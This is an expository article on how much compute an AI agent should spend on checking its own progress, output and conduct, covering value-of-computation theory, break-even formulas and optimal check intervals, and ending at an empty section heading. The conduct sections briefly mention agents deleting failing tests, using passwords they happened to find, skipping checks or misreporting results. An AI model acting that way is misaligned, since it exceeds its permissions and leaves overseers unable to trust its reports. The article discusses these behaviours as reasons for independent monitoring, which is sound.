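# How Much Compute Should an AI Agent Spend on Monitoring Itself?

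## What self-monitoring is and why it costs compute

Self-monitoring is computation used to check an artificial intelligence (AI) agent's progress, output or conduct. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a test runner and reading the results. The agent may do the checking itself, or its operator (the firm or person running it) may pay for a monitor to do it. Either way, checking draws on the same limited supply of computation as task work, which is the computation that directly produces the requested result.

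A coding agent with a budget of 10,000 tokens, the short chunks of text in which language models read and write, can use them to write more code, run the tests again, or reread its own change for mistakes. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) gave this budget to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on 15 hard programming tasks and varied the split. The system solved 14 tasks with 80% of the tokens for writing code and 10% each for running tests and for review. With 80% for review and 10% for writing, it solved one, probably partly because a tenth of the budget leaves about 1,000 tokens for a program and no reviewer can repair code that the agent had no room to write. Dropping the checks altogether also did worse than the 80% writing split, as the same model solved about 10 of the 15 tasks in a single attempt without any feedback.

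On those tasks, some checking was worth the compute it used, but a great deal of it was disastrous. An operator first needs to know when a check is worth its compute, and then how the right amount of checking changes as agents become more reliable, mistakes become more serious and tasks get longer. Another question is whether firms that compete on price and speed do less checking than would be good for everyone their agents affect.

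### Progress, correctness and conduct

A progress check tests whether the current approach is working. Agents have been poor at this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. They compared the 230 problems that every model solved with the 100 that every model failed. The models generally used more tokens on the failures, whereas an agent that could recognise a hopeless task would have stopped early. The increase was under half a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese model. The more expensive runs on a given problem also contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. An operator can impose a crude progress check from outside. In *LoLBench*, a test of large software changes, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ended any run that went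 an hour without observable progress.

A correctness check concerns whether the output is right. For code this usually means running tests, and for a written answer it may mean looking up the claims.

An agent's conduct is separate from the quality of its output. Good conduct means staying within its permissions, which cover the files, accounts and machines it may touch and the money it may spend. Good output is weak evidence of good conduct, because an agent that deletes a failing test or uses a password it happened to find may still hand in a program that works. To catch this, a monitor has to check the agent's steps as well as the result, which gives it much more to read. A correctness check can often wait until the work is finished, but a conduct check that runs after the agent has sent an email or wiped a disk can report the damage but is too late to prevent it.

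### Who does the checking

The simplest checker is the agent itself, which can reread its work or run a test partway through a task. It already has the whole history in its context, but that history includes the reasoning that led to any mistake.

A second copy of the same model can act as the reviewer. In Li and Shi's system, two copies of Claude have different instructions. The reviewer receives the test results and lists defects for the first copy to fix. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, this pair solved all 15 tasks in each of three runs, using an average of 1,029 output tokens per task. A single agent that wrote, tested and revised by itself solved 97.8% of the tasks and used an average of 1,431. The difference in tasks solved could be due to chance. Li and Shi attribute the pair's lower token use partly to the reviewer receiving only the information it needs to locate the fault.

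The remaining possibility is a separate monitor that the operator pays for and the agent does not control. It can be another language model that reads each action before it takes effect, or a few lines of ordinary code. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, used the simplest kind of controller, a ledger that counted tokens and blocked the agent's next call if it would exceed the cap. Independence matters most when the monitor checks conduct, because an agent that oversteps its permissions may also skip its own check or misreport the result.

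Li and Shi argue that if two copies of a model share the same instructions as well as the same trained weights, a critique by one of them adds no information about the right answer. A test run does add information, because the result depends on how the program actually behaves. Their point about information is sound, but it doesn't settle whether rereading is useful, because a model may fail on its first attempt to use information it already has. In one of Li and Shi's own comparisons, review without any test results raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 13 out of 15.

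### Verifiers and their mistakes

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a piece of work is correct or acceptable. It can miss an error, or it can raise a false alarm by rejecting or flagging sound work. When it misses an error, the operator has used compute on the check and still suffers the effects of the fault. When it raises a false alarm, the agent uses tokens to redo good work and may break it.

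A check can miss most of the errors it is meant to catch. Li and Shi had a vision–language model, which takes images as well as text, judge 15 academic figures from screenshots. It rated 14 of them perfect. A program that measured the layout found only 3 clean, so the judge had passed at least 11 of the 12 flawed figures. Many of the faults lay outside the frame of the screenshot, so more thought about the image would not have revealed them. When Li and Shi used the same kind of judge to guide revisions of slides, the layouts got worse.

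Responding to a failed check also takes compute. The agent may patch the fault or roll back, discarding all work since the last check that passed. The check interval, the number of steps between two checks, therefore limits how much work a rollback can discard, provided the earlier checks were accurate.

### Where the tokens go

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, rather than to train it. Customers mostly pay for it by the token. Bai and colleagues explain that usually output tokens cost the most because the model generates them one at a time, fresh input costs less, and input that the provider has already processed and cached costs the least.

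Agents process a large amount of input. On LoLBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the company's Claude Code program, took about 166 turns per task, read 17.7 million tokens and generated about 150,000, at an average cost of $15.30. The input is so large because the model receives the accumulated history again at every turn. In a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that rereading this history from cache, though cheap per token, made up the largest part of the cost in every phase of the work because of its volume. Running tests adds text to the history, which the model then rereads at every later turn.

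A check that an agent runs within its own history therefore takes more compute late in a long task than early on. A fresh copy that reads only the finished change avoids most of that compute, but has less information about how the change was made.

Estimates of how much agents already spend on checking differ widely. Bai and colleagues classed 16.59% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rounds as validation, meaning tests and regression checks. *Tokenomics* (2026), a study of where coding agents' tokens go, put code review at 59.4% of all tokens over 30 tasks. It studied ChatDev, a system in which several agents play the roles in a software team, with GPT-5 as the model. Much of the difference comes from how checking is measured. ChatDev's review phase includes a good deal of repair, since one agent criticises the program and another rewrites it. Bai and colleagues also counted rounds, while *Tokenomics*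 counted tokens.

Monitoring overhead is the compute used for monitoring as a percentage of the compute being monitored. It is a stricter measure than monitoring's share of the total budget. If an operator uses 2,000 tokens for review and 8,000 for task work, review takes 20% of the budget, but the overhead is 25%.

Whether these amounts matter depends on whether the budget limits what the agent can do. Nabi and colleagues tested this with a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 136 program repairs, with four runs each. In their set-up, the agent submits a program at each turn and learns how many hidden tests it passed, so a cap cuts off further attempts and further checks together. A cap of 1,532 tokens reduced the share of runs that succeeded from 73.5% to 53.5%, and the tokens spent per success from 13,720 to 1,179. The additional successes without the cap each took far more tokens, so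 whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on how valuable those successes are.

### The value of a computation

Metareasoning, the theory of such decisions, is older than AI agents. It deals with which computations to perform and when to stop, and it began as a criticism of standard decision theory, which assumes that thinking uses no resources. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem in 1967, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Under standard decision theory, a person who must bet on a remote digit of π should compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

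The British statistician I. J. Good had by then proposed taking into account the resources that reasoning uses, in a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society published as *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992). He later called rationality that accounts for these resources "Type II" and rationality that ignores them "Type I". Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the next step to 1968, when Good suggested using the idea to control a chess program's search and James Matheson independently treated the choice of computations as a separate decision problem.

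Computer scientists took this up in the late 1980s. Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), distinguished what a computation contributes to solving a problem from its drawbacks, including delay. In his standard example, from Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman's *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. An unnecessary ventilator exposes her to a long hospital stay and to pneumonia. If her lungs are failing and nobody acts, her heart may stop. More computation gives a better estimate of whether she needs the ventilator, but the treatment loses value with every minute of delay. The program should stop computing and act once the expected value of further computation falls below zero, though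 Horvitz and colleagues warn that working out this value in real time can itself take a lot of computation.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its best-known form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Russell gave a compact version of the working rule in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), which is to perform the computation with the highest net value, repeat until none has positive value, then make the best move. A computation that cannot change the choice of move has no value, so the program skips it. Russell tested the rule in the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, the standard method at the time. His program won six of eight games against an opponent that looked six moves ahead, and it examined about 76,000 positions compared with the opponent's 4.6 million.

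In words, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's later decisions, minus its cost. Write *a* for the action the agent would take now and *a′* for the action it will take after computation *c*, which may or may not be the same. Then

VOC(*c*) = E[U(*a′*)] − E[U(*a*)] − cost(*c*)

where U is utility, a numerical measure of how good the outcome is, and E is the average over what the computation might reveal.

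Suppose a coding agent has a patch that is 90% likely to be correct. Shipping a correct patch is worth 100, shipping a faulty one is worth −500, and holding the patch back is worth 0. Shipping without a test has an expected value of 90 − 50 = 40. A perfect test would let the agent ship only correct patches, for an expected value of 90. If the test uses compute worth 20, running it gains 90 − 40 − 20 = 30, so the agent should run it. If the agent would ship the patch whatever the result, the test would change nothing and lose the 20. The break-even conditions for imperfect checks use the same subtraction.

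Applying the formula to one computation at a time can undervalue computations that work together. Reading one file of a large change will rarely alter the decision to ship, so each file may seem not worth reading even when reviewing all of them is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues prove that a rule that looks only one computation ahead never computes when the best policy would stop, but may stop too soon. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation by assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards, and subtracts the cost of the whole sequence. The average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation, which for the patch is 50/20, or 2.5 checks.

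Designers of current systems still use the idea in modified form. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to agents that operate graphical interfaces, weighing reasoning, evidence gathering and verification by what they add to later actions. *DeepJEPA* (2026) uses nearly the same formula to decide how long a model should refine a prediction, but trains on the reduction in prediction error because the improvement in the final decision can't be observed. Any agent that sets its own level of checking faces a version of this problem, since it can't observe the outcome of a check it skipped.

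The value of a computation also depends on whose utility is counted. Horvitz defined it relative to whoever relies on the computation, "a system user, a robot, or a computational subsystem". For an AI agent, that could be the agent itself, whose training may have rewarded finished tasks more than careful ones; the operator, who pays for the compute; or the public. Harm to people other than the firm running the agent is an external loss. If outsiders bear 400 of the 500 lost on a faulty patch, the operator expects 90 − 10 = 80 from shipping untested and 90 − 20 = 70 from testing first. The test was worth 30 when everyone's losses counted, but it is worth −10 to the operator, who decides whether to run it.

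## Theory: when a single check is worth its cost

If a check were perfect, the operator would only have to compare the losses it prevents with the compute it uses. Real checks miss some faults and reject some sound work, and both mistakes make checking less valuable. A short formula accounts for them.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent has finished a piece of work and will hand it over unless a check raises an alarm. The work is faulty with probability *p*. The check raises an alarm on faulty work with probability *d* and on sound work with probability *f*. A fault that the check misses costs *L*, every alarm leads to a repair that costs *r*, and the check itself costs *c*. Assume for now that a repair always leaves the work sound.

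| Work | Result of check | Probability | Loss without check | Loss with check (excluding *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Alarm | *p*·*d* | *L* | *r* |
| Faulty | Pass | *p*·(1 − *d*) | *L* | *L* |
| Sound | Alarm | (1 − *p*)·*f* | 0 | *r* |
| Sound | Pass | (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*) | 0 | 0 |

Apart from its own cost, the check makes a difference only when it raises an alarm. It saves *L* − *r* on faulty work and wastes *r* on sound work. A missed fault costs *L* with or without the check, so it drops out of the comparison. This gives

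value of the check = *p*·*d*·(*L* − *r*) − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*r* − *c*

Take some purely illustrative numbers: *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1, *L* = 100, *r* = 5 and *c* = 1. If 5% of the agent's work is faulty, the check is worth 3.8 − 0.475 − 1, or about +2.3. If only 1% is faulty, it is worth 0.76 − 0.495 − 1, or about −0.7. The same check at the same stakes has become a waste because the agent has improved. Setting the value to zero gives the break-even error rate:

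*p*\* = (*c* + *f*·*r*) / (*d*·(*L* − *r*) + *f*·*r*)

In this example, the check breaks even at an error rate of 1.5/76.5, or about 2%. It can still be worthwhile below that rate if a fault causes a large enough loss. The break-even loss per fault is about 42 for the agent with a 5% error rate and about 192 for the agent with a 1% error rate.

The assumption about repairs is optimistic because an agent that reworks correct code may break it. If a needless repair does this with probability *b*, and nobody catches the new fault, the check's expected benefit falls by a further (1 − *p*)·*f*·*b*·*L*. At the 5% error rate, the check would no longer be worth running once *b* passed about 24%. OpenAI's code reviewer relies on a similar comparison of benefits and false alarms.

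In practice *p* may be the hardest of these numbers to obtain, and a bad estimate can stop the agent from checking at all. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a gate that decides whether an agent should act on remembered facts, check them first or decline to act. They tested it on 600 simulated messaging and device-settings tasks, many with a deliberately outdated memory. When they gave the gate raw confidence scores, it ran no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases. After they used training data to convert the scores into realistic error probabilities, the gate spent an average of 1.17 cost units per task on checks and let no harmful actions through.

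### Checks that cannot change the action

The formula assumes the agent repairs its work after an alarm. If the agent would hand over the work anyway, the check saves nothing and its value is −*c*.

If the agent will hand over the work whatever the check finds, the check does not reduce the expected loss. With the illustrative numbers and a 5% error rate, an alarm raises the probability of a fault to about 30%, and a pass lowers it to about 1.2%. Alarms occur 13.5% of the time and passes 86.5%, so the average probability is still 5%, and the expected loss from handing over the work is still 5. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed action, so long as the check leaves the world unchanged and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. A planner that valued checks by how much they lowered the expected loss of a fixed action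 would therefore never run one.

Even a fairly accurate check can be useless in this way. Suppose the error rate falls to 0.5%. The chance of a fault after an alarm is then only 3.9%. Ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of 3.9, which is less than the loss of 5 from a repair. The agent should therefore ignore the alarm, so it has no reason to run the check.

The size of the possible improvement matters too. Russell gives a formula for the benefit of studying a move that is not the current favourite. If the favourite has value α, and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the other move's value after the computation, the expected benefit is

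∫ (*x* − α)·*p*(*x*) d*x*, taken over values of *x* above α

A check adds value only when its result makes another move look better than the one the agent currently prefers, and it does so in proportion to how much better that move looks. A test that compares two nearly equal patches may therefore be very likely to change the agent's choice and still be worth little.

### The range of stakes in which a check pays

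In the break-even formula, the value of a check rises without limit as *L* increases, because the agent's only alternative to checking is to hand over the work and risk the loss. Most agents can also decline to act, which caps the loss that a check can prevent.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the point with a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. If the agent is sending routine printed documents, the risk of a wrong address is too small to justify checking, so it should send them. If it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to send the item if it can't. The memory is the same in both cases, so a score computed from the memory alone can't determine whether the agent should check.

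They prove a general version for a simple case. A fact is wrong with probability *p*, and declining to act incurs a fixed loss *k*. Acting incurs no loss if the fact is right and a loss of *L* if it is wrong. One check is available, and it gives the right answer with probability *q*, which is above one half and the same for true and false facts. Only *L* varies. The probability that the fact is wrong is *p*⁺ after the check confirms it and *p*⁻ after the check contradicts it.

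If *L* is below *k*/*p*⁻, acting has an expected loss below *k* even after a contradiction, so the agent always acts. If *L* is above *k*/*p*⁺, acting has an expected loss above *k* even after a confirmation, so the agent always declines. In both ranges the check wastes *c*. Between them, the agent acts after a confirmation and declines after a contradiction. The value of the check before subtracting *c* rises from zero at *L* = *k*/*p*⁻ to a peak at *L* = *k*/*p*, where an agent without the check would be indifferent between acting and declining, then falls back to zero at *L* = *k*/*p*⁺. Subtracting *c* narrows the range where the check is worthwhile at both ends, and a large enough *c* eliminates it.

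As another example, suppose *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9, *k* = 10 and *c* = 1. A confirmation lowers the probability of error to about 1.2%, and a contradiction raises it to 50%.

| Loss if the fact is wrong | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about 31 | Act without checking |
| From about 31 to 720 | Check, then act only if the check confirms the fact |
| Above 720 | Decline without checking |

The upper limit depends heavily on how reliable the check is. Raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the limit from 720 to 7,920. If the check is perfect, a confirmation removes all the risk, so there is no upper limit as long as the check costs less than (1 − *p*)·*k*, which is 9 here. At very high stakes, an operator should therefore look for a better check or combine several independent ones, though repeated checks introduce other problems.

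Wang and colleagues also rescaled the loss to three levels while keeping the action and the memory the same, with 500 simulated cases at each level. Their gate ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. At the high level it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. At the medium level both versions let harmful actions through in 64.2% of cases, presumably because those losses were too small to trigger more checks. The gate's protection therefore depends on who sets *L*, and an operator who leaves out losses to other people will set it too low. The rise in checking is consistent with the lower threshold, but support for the upper threshold comes from the proof.

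Checking everything is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. On the full set of messaging and settings tasks, a policy that ran every check its budget allowed used 1.98 cost units per task and still let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases, because it did not account for the remaining risk before acting. The gate used 1.22 units and let none through. It did less well in AppWorld, a separate simulation of everyday apps, where harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases. There it used 21% fewer cost units on checks than a policy that chose all its checks in advance, but the agent completed 28% of its tasks, compared with 30.5% under the other policy.

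### Checks that pay only in combination

So far we have assumed that the agent can run only one check before deciding. When several are available, the simplest approach is to value each as if it were the last computation before acting. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called this the single-step assumption. This estimate is myopic because it ignores what the agent might learn from later checks. They showed that the assumption does not hold in general, although it worked well in Othello.

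*Learning to select computations* gives an example in which the assumption fails. An emergency manager must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. Evacuating has a loss of 1, and staying has a loss of 20 if the tornado hits the city badly. The initial probability of a bad hit is 10%, so staying has an expected loss of 2 and the manager should evacuate. A simulation that predicts no serious damage lowers the probability to 5%. Staying then has an expected loss of 1, the same as evacuating, so one simulation can't improve the decision and its myopic value is zero. Two such results lower the probability to 3.3% and the expected loss to 0.67, so the manager should stay. The chance of getting both is 85.5%, so running two simulations is worth about 0.29.

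The same thing happens when an action depends on several facts. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to make a payment using a remembered account number and a remembered amount, each with an independent 20% chance of being wrong. A wrong payment costs 100, not paying costs 10, and a perfect check of either fact costs 1. Without checks, paying has a 36% chance of error and an expected loss of 36, so the agent should not pay. If it confirms only the account number, the amount still has a 20% chance of being wrong. Paying then has an expected loss of 20, so the agent should still not pay. The same is true if it confirms only the amount. Either check alone is therefore worth −1, because it costs 1 and never changes the decision. Now suppose the agent checks the account number first and checks the amount only if the account number is right. It can then pay safely 64% of the time, and its expected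 loss, including the checks, falls from 10 to 5.4, a gain of 4.6.

In simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues found that evaluating checks in pairs made a large difference. When their gate evaluated only one check at a time, it approved just 17% of the safe actions and declined the rest because no single check appeared worth running. When it evaluated pairs whenever no single check was worthwhile, it approved all of the safe actions and still no harmful ones, but the average cost of checking rose from 0.06 to 1.21 units. These figures come from the data they used to tune the gate.

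The myopic rule can still help an agent decide when to stop. Hay and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal if an agent following the rule would stop now and after every possible sequence of further results. The payment agent does not meet this condition. Once it has confirmed the account number, checking the amount is worth 7, so stopping at the outset would be a mistake.

In an experiment with 25 options, Hay and colleagues found that lowering the penalty for each computation soon stopped helping the myopic rule, because the rule quickly reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. They got better results from a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time, so the planning stays manageable.

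Another approach is to set limits on the value of the best sequence of computations. If each further computation improves decisions on average, the sequence is worth at least as much as its first computation alone and at most as much as perfect information, before costs. For the payment agent, these limits are 0 and 6.4. An operator can quickly rule out any check that costs more than the upper limit.

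*Learning to select computations* uses these limits in a method called Bayesian metalevel policy search. The method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of the myopic value and the value of perfect information, minus a cost term, and learns the weights by trial and error. In a task where a program gathered evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction, it scored 20% higher on average than the myopic rule at costs where the best policy gathered more than one piece of evidence. In a task with two to five options, the best policy scored 0.66 on average, the learned one 0.65, the myopic one 0.60, and one that always computed for as long as possible 0.20. The myopic rule lost about a tenth of the achievable score by stopping too early, while the policy that always computed lost about 70% by never stopping early.

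The myopic estimate is most accurate when the penalty for computation is high. In the yes-or-no task, a correct prediction earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. An exact calculation of the value of computation matched the myopic estimate once the penalty for each piece of evidence reached 0.1. At a penalty of 0.001, perfect information had the larger weight. An agent that can run only one check loses nothing by treating it as the last, but an agent with a small penalty per check should look further ahead.

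Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, reach a similar conclusion for programs that plan several moves ahead. In their example, a player chooses between a room with two boxes and a room with five, then takes one box from that room. Each box holds an unknown amount of money. If each is equally likely to hold 0 or 100, both rooms are worth 50 to a player who can't look inside the boxes first. But if the player can look inside every box in the chosen room before taking one, the room with two is worth 75 and the room with five about 97. The value of a course of action therefore depends on how much checking will be possible later.

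Sezener and Dayan call the value with no further computation "static" and the value with all uncertainty resolved "dynamic", and prove that the true value lies between them. In a version of peg solitaire, the program that used static values was the best when little computation was available, and the program that used dynamic values tied for best when a lot was available.

Looking further ahead also takes computation. Sezener and Dayan warn that their method may be worthwhile only if the computations it chooses between require a lot of compute. In the tornado example, choosing which city to simulate next took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while each simulation took 15 minutes to 16 hours. An agent deciding whether to run a two-second test can spend much less time on such planning.

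### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

A reasoner that updates its beliefs correctly and then chooses the best action can never expect to do worse by making a free check. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, but Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

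The philosopher Skyrms gives a short version of the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let *g*(*i*, *j*) be the probability of result *i* multiplied by the expected utility of action *j* given that result. A reasoner who acts now must choose one action for all results, so the expected utility is the largest value of Σ*ᵢ* *g*(*i*, *j*) over the available actions. A reasoner who waits can choose the best action for each result, so the expected utility is the sum over *i* of the largest *g*(*i*, *j*). Waiting cannot be worse, because the reasoner can still take the same action whatever the result. It is no better if one action is best for every result, because the check then cannot change the action.

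Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet pays $1 if it succeeds and loses $2 if it fails, so the best choice is not to bet. One horse has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, and the other has the same chance in sunshine. After hearing an accurate weather forecast, the bettor can back the favoured horse and expect to gain 25 cents.

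The proof covers noisy checks, because the reasoner can allow for how often an alarm is false. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to uncertain evidence, such as a vaguely worded review that leaves the reader only somewhat more doubtful.

The break-even formula can nevertheless give a negative value for a free check. Take a check that is no better than a coin toss, with *d* = *f* = 0.5, and keep *L* = 100 and *r* = 5. At a 2% error rate it is worth 0.95 − 2.45 = −1.5 even if it costs nothing to run. The loss comes from repairing the work after every alarm. An ideal reasoner would recognise that the alarm contains no information and hand over the work as planned. For a reasoner that would otherwise hand over the work but can ignore alarms, the formula becomes

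value of the check = max(0, *p*·*d*·(*L* − *r*) − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*r*) − *c*

and the most it can lose is the cost of the check.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the check does not alter what it examines. He recalls a film in which Costello must keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. An agent makes the same mistake if it tests a deletion script on the only copy of the data. The proof also assumes that the reasoner is certain to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

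That certainty is misplaced for a language model that cannot ignore a bad check. The model may give a reviewer's complaint more weight than the reviewer's record justifies. Or it may judge the complaint to be wrong and rewrite the work anyway, because its training or instructions push it to respond. The proof assumes that the model remains free to act as it would have without the check, and in either case it can't be relied on to do so. Experimenters have measured cases in which extra computation makes models' answers worse.

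Neth shows that doubt alone undermines the argument. A reasoner that always updates correctly, but gives some probability to failing, can be rationally required to refuse free information. Neth rejects the objection that a fully rational reasoner would have no such doubt. How someone will update is an empirical matter, he argues, since a stroke could impair anyone's reasoning, and rationality should not demand certainty about it. Neth's reply is strong, and it is stronger still for an operator who has seen an agent give in to mistaken reviews.

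The operator also differs from the ideal reasoner in deciding whether someone else, the agent, should receive information before acting. Neth notes that the argument does not apply to such decisions, as Good himself recognised in 1974. The operator may reasonably expect the agent to respond badly to a reviewer's comments, but can still benefit from the check by passing on an alarm only when the probability of a real fault, multiplied by *L*, exceeds the cost of the repair.

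## Theory: how often to check and what share of the budget it takes

On a long task, an agent has to decide whether and when to check its work. Checking too often uses compute that the task needs, but if the checks are too far apart, the agent may build on a mistake for many steps before finding it.

### Dividing time between planning and execution

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked how a program should divide its time between planning a solution and carrying it out. They wrote the total time as

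*t* = *t*ₑ + *t*ₘ + *t*ₘₘ

where *t*ₑ is the time spent executing the solution, *t*ₘ is the time spent planning it, and *t*ₘₘ is the time spent working out the split itself.

In the simplest case, the program does no planning and only decides when to stop. Suppose its answer after *t*ₑ seconds has a value of 1 − e^(−0.1·*t*ₑ), which rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. If each second of delay subtracts 0.04 from that value, the program should stop after 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If each second subtracts 0.08, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, for a net value of 0.02.

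Planning helps by making execution faster. When the program has to reach a fixed standard, it should plan until one more second of planning saves only one second of execution. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate in the formula above is 0.1 without planning and each second of planning adds 0.02 to it. Reaching 90% of the full value takes 23.0 seconds without planning. Total time is shortest with 5.7 seconds of planning and 10.7 seconds of execution, so planning takes 35% of the total. If each second of planning added less than about 0.0043 to the rate, planning would always take more time than it saved, and the program should not plan at all.

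In this model, all the planning happens before execution, but an agent checks itself throughout the task, and each result affects what it should do next.

### Monitoring when each look has a price

An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any point and still give a usable answer, and the answer gets better the longer the algorithm runs. A route planner that keeps shortening a delivery route is an example. In *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) compare fixing the running time in advance with checking progress along the way and deciding each time whether to continue.

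Checking progress is useful only when progress is uncertain. Suppose an algorithm starts with an answer worth 20 and will improve it to 100 after either 2 or 10 minutes, with equal probability, and each minute of delay subtracts 5 from the value. Always stopping at 2 minutes gives an expected value of 60 − 10 = 50, and always stopping at 10 minutes gives 100 − 50 = 50. A program that checks at 2 minutes can stop if the better answer has arrived and continue to 10 minutes if it hasn't, for an average of 70. The check is therefore worth up to 20. A second check at 5 minutes would be worth nothing, because an answer that hasn't improved by 2 minutes won't improve until 10.

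An agent can also use the myopic rule to decide when to stop. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the rule is optimal if applying it takes negligible time, improvements shrink as the answer gets better, and each further unit of delay loses at least as much value as the one before. The rule makes the agent stop too soon when an algorithm makes little progress for a while and then improves sharply.

Their alternative is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible moment. At each time and each level of quality, it compares the value of stopping with the expected value of continuing and making the best decision later. This produces a table that the program can consult as it runs. If checking uses resources, the program also has to choose how long to run before the next check. An earlier paper, *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996), took into account both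 the resources used by checking and how accurately the monitor can estimate the quality of the current answer. These estimates are often poor. For example, a route planner can measure its current route at 250 kilometres, but it can't calculate how close that is to the shortest route without knowing the shortest route's length.

Researchers working on robots and planners reached similar conclusions. *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* (Hansen, 1994) argued that when sensing has a cost, the best policy usually lies between sensing after every action and never sensing, and that the interval should depend on the agent's situation. For tasks with deadlines, *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) showed that a program can compute the best monitoring rule from a model of the task, or learn the same rule from experience if it has no model.

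### The square-root law

These methods need detailed data on how an algorithm's answers improve over time. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model of the task to derive a formula for the best interval between checks.

An agent has to complete *n* steps in order. Each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and one wrong step invalidates every step after it. The agent runs a check after every *k* steps. The check is always accurate and uses *c* times as much compute as one step of task work. If it finds a fault, the agent rolls back and redoes the whole *k*-step segment.

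One attempt at a segment costs *k* + *c*. All *k* steps are right with probability (1 − ε)^*k*, so the agent needs (1 − ε)^(−*k*) attempts on average. There are *n*/*k* segments, which gives an expected total cost of

*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*)·(*k* + *c*)·(1 − ε)^(−*k*)

To find the lowest cost, write β for −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when errors are rare. The logarithm of *T*(*k*)/*n* is ln(1 + *c*/*k*) + β*k*. Its derivative is zero when *k*² + *ck* = *c*/β, so the best interval is

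*k*\* = ½·(√(*c*² + 4*c*/β) − *c*) ≈ √(*c*/ε)

The approximation comes from balancing the compute spent on checks against the compute spent on redoing work. For each step of the task, the agent spends *c*/*k* on checks. It also spends about ε*k* on redoing work, because a segment contains an error with probability of about ε*k* and the agent then repeats all *k* steps. A longer interval lowers the first amount and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so checks and redone work each take about √(*c*·ε) per step.

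The table gives the results for a check that costs as much as one step.

| Error rate per step | Best interval (steps) | Monitoring overhead | Total cost compared with an error-free, unchecked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 25% | +53% |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 10–11% | +22% |
| 0.1% | 31 | 3.2% | +6.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1% | +2.0% |

As agents become more reliable, they should check themselves less often, but the interval between checks should grow more slowly than reliability. An agent that makes a hundredth as many errors should go ten times as long between checks. Similarly, a check that uses a quarter as much compute should run about twice as often.

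According to the formula, the best interval between checks does not depend on the length of the task, so a task of 10,000 steps needs ten times as many checks as one of 1,000 steps but spends the same share of its budget on them. Leaving all the checking to the end becomes more wasteful as tasks get longer. At an error rate of 1%, a 16-step task with a single final check uses about 25% more compute than an error-free run, which is close to the best the agent can do. A 100-step task uses 2.8 times as much compute as an error-free run, and a 1,000-step task uses about 23,000 times as much, because the agent almost never gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake.

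The square-root rule comes from work on computer crashes. A program that runs for days can save copies of its state, called checkpoints, so that it doesn't have to start over after a crash. In 1974 J. W. Young worked out that the best interval between checkpoints is about √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures), and J. Daly refined the result in 2006. With 1/ε as the average number of steps between failures, Young's interval is longer than the agent's by a factor of √2. Zhao and colleagues explain that a crash is obvious at once and so loses half an interval's work on average, while an agent's error stays hidden until the next check and so loses the whole interval. Researchers who study silent errors in computing, such as corrupted memory, had already dropped the factor of √2 for this reason.

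### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

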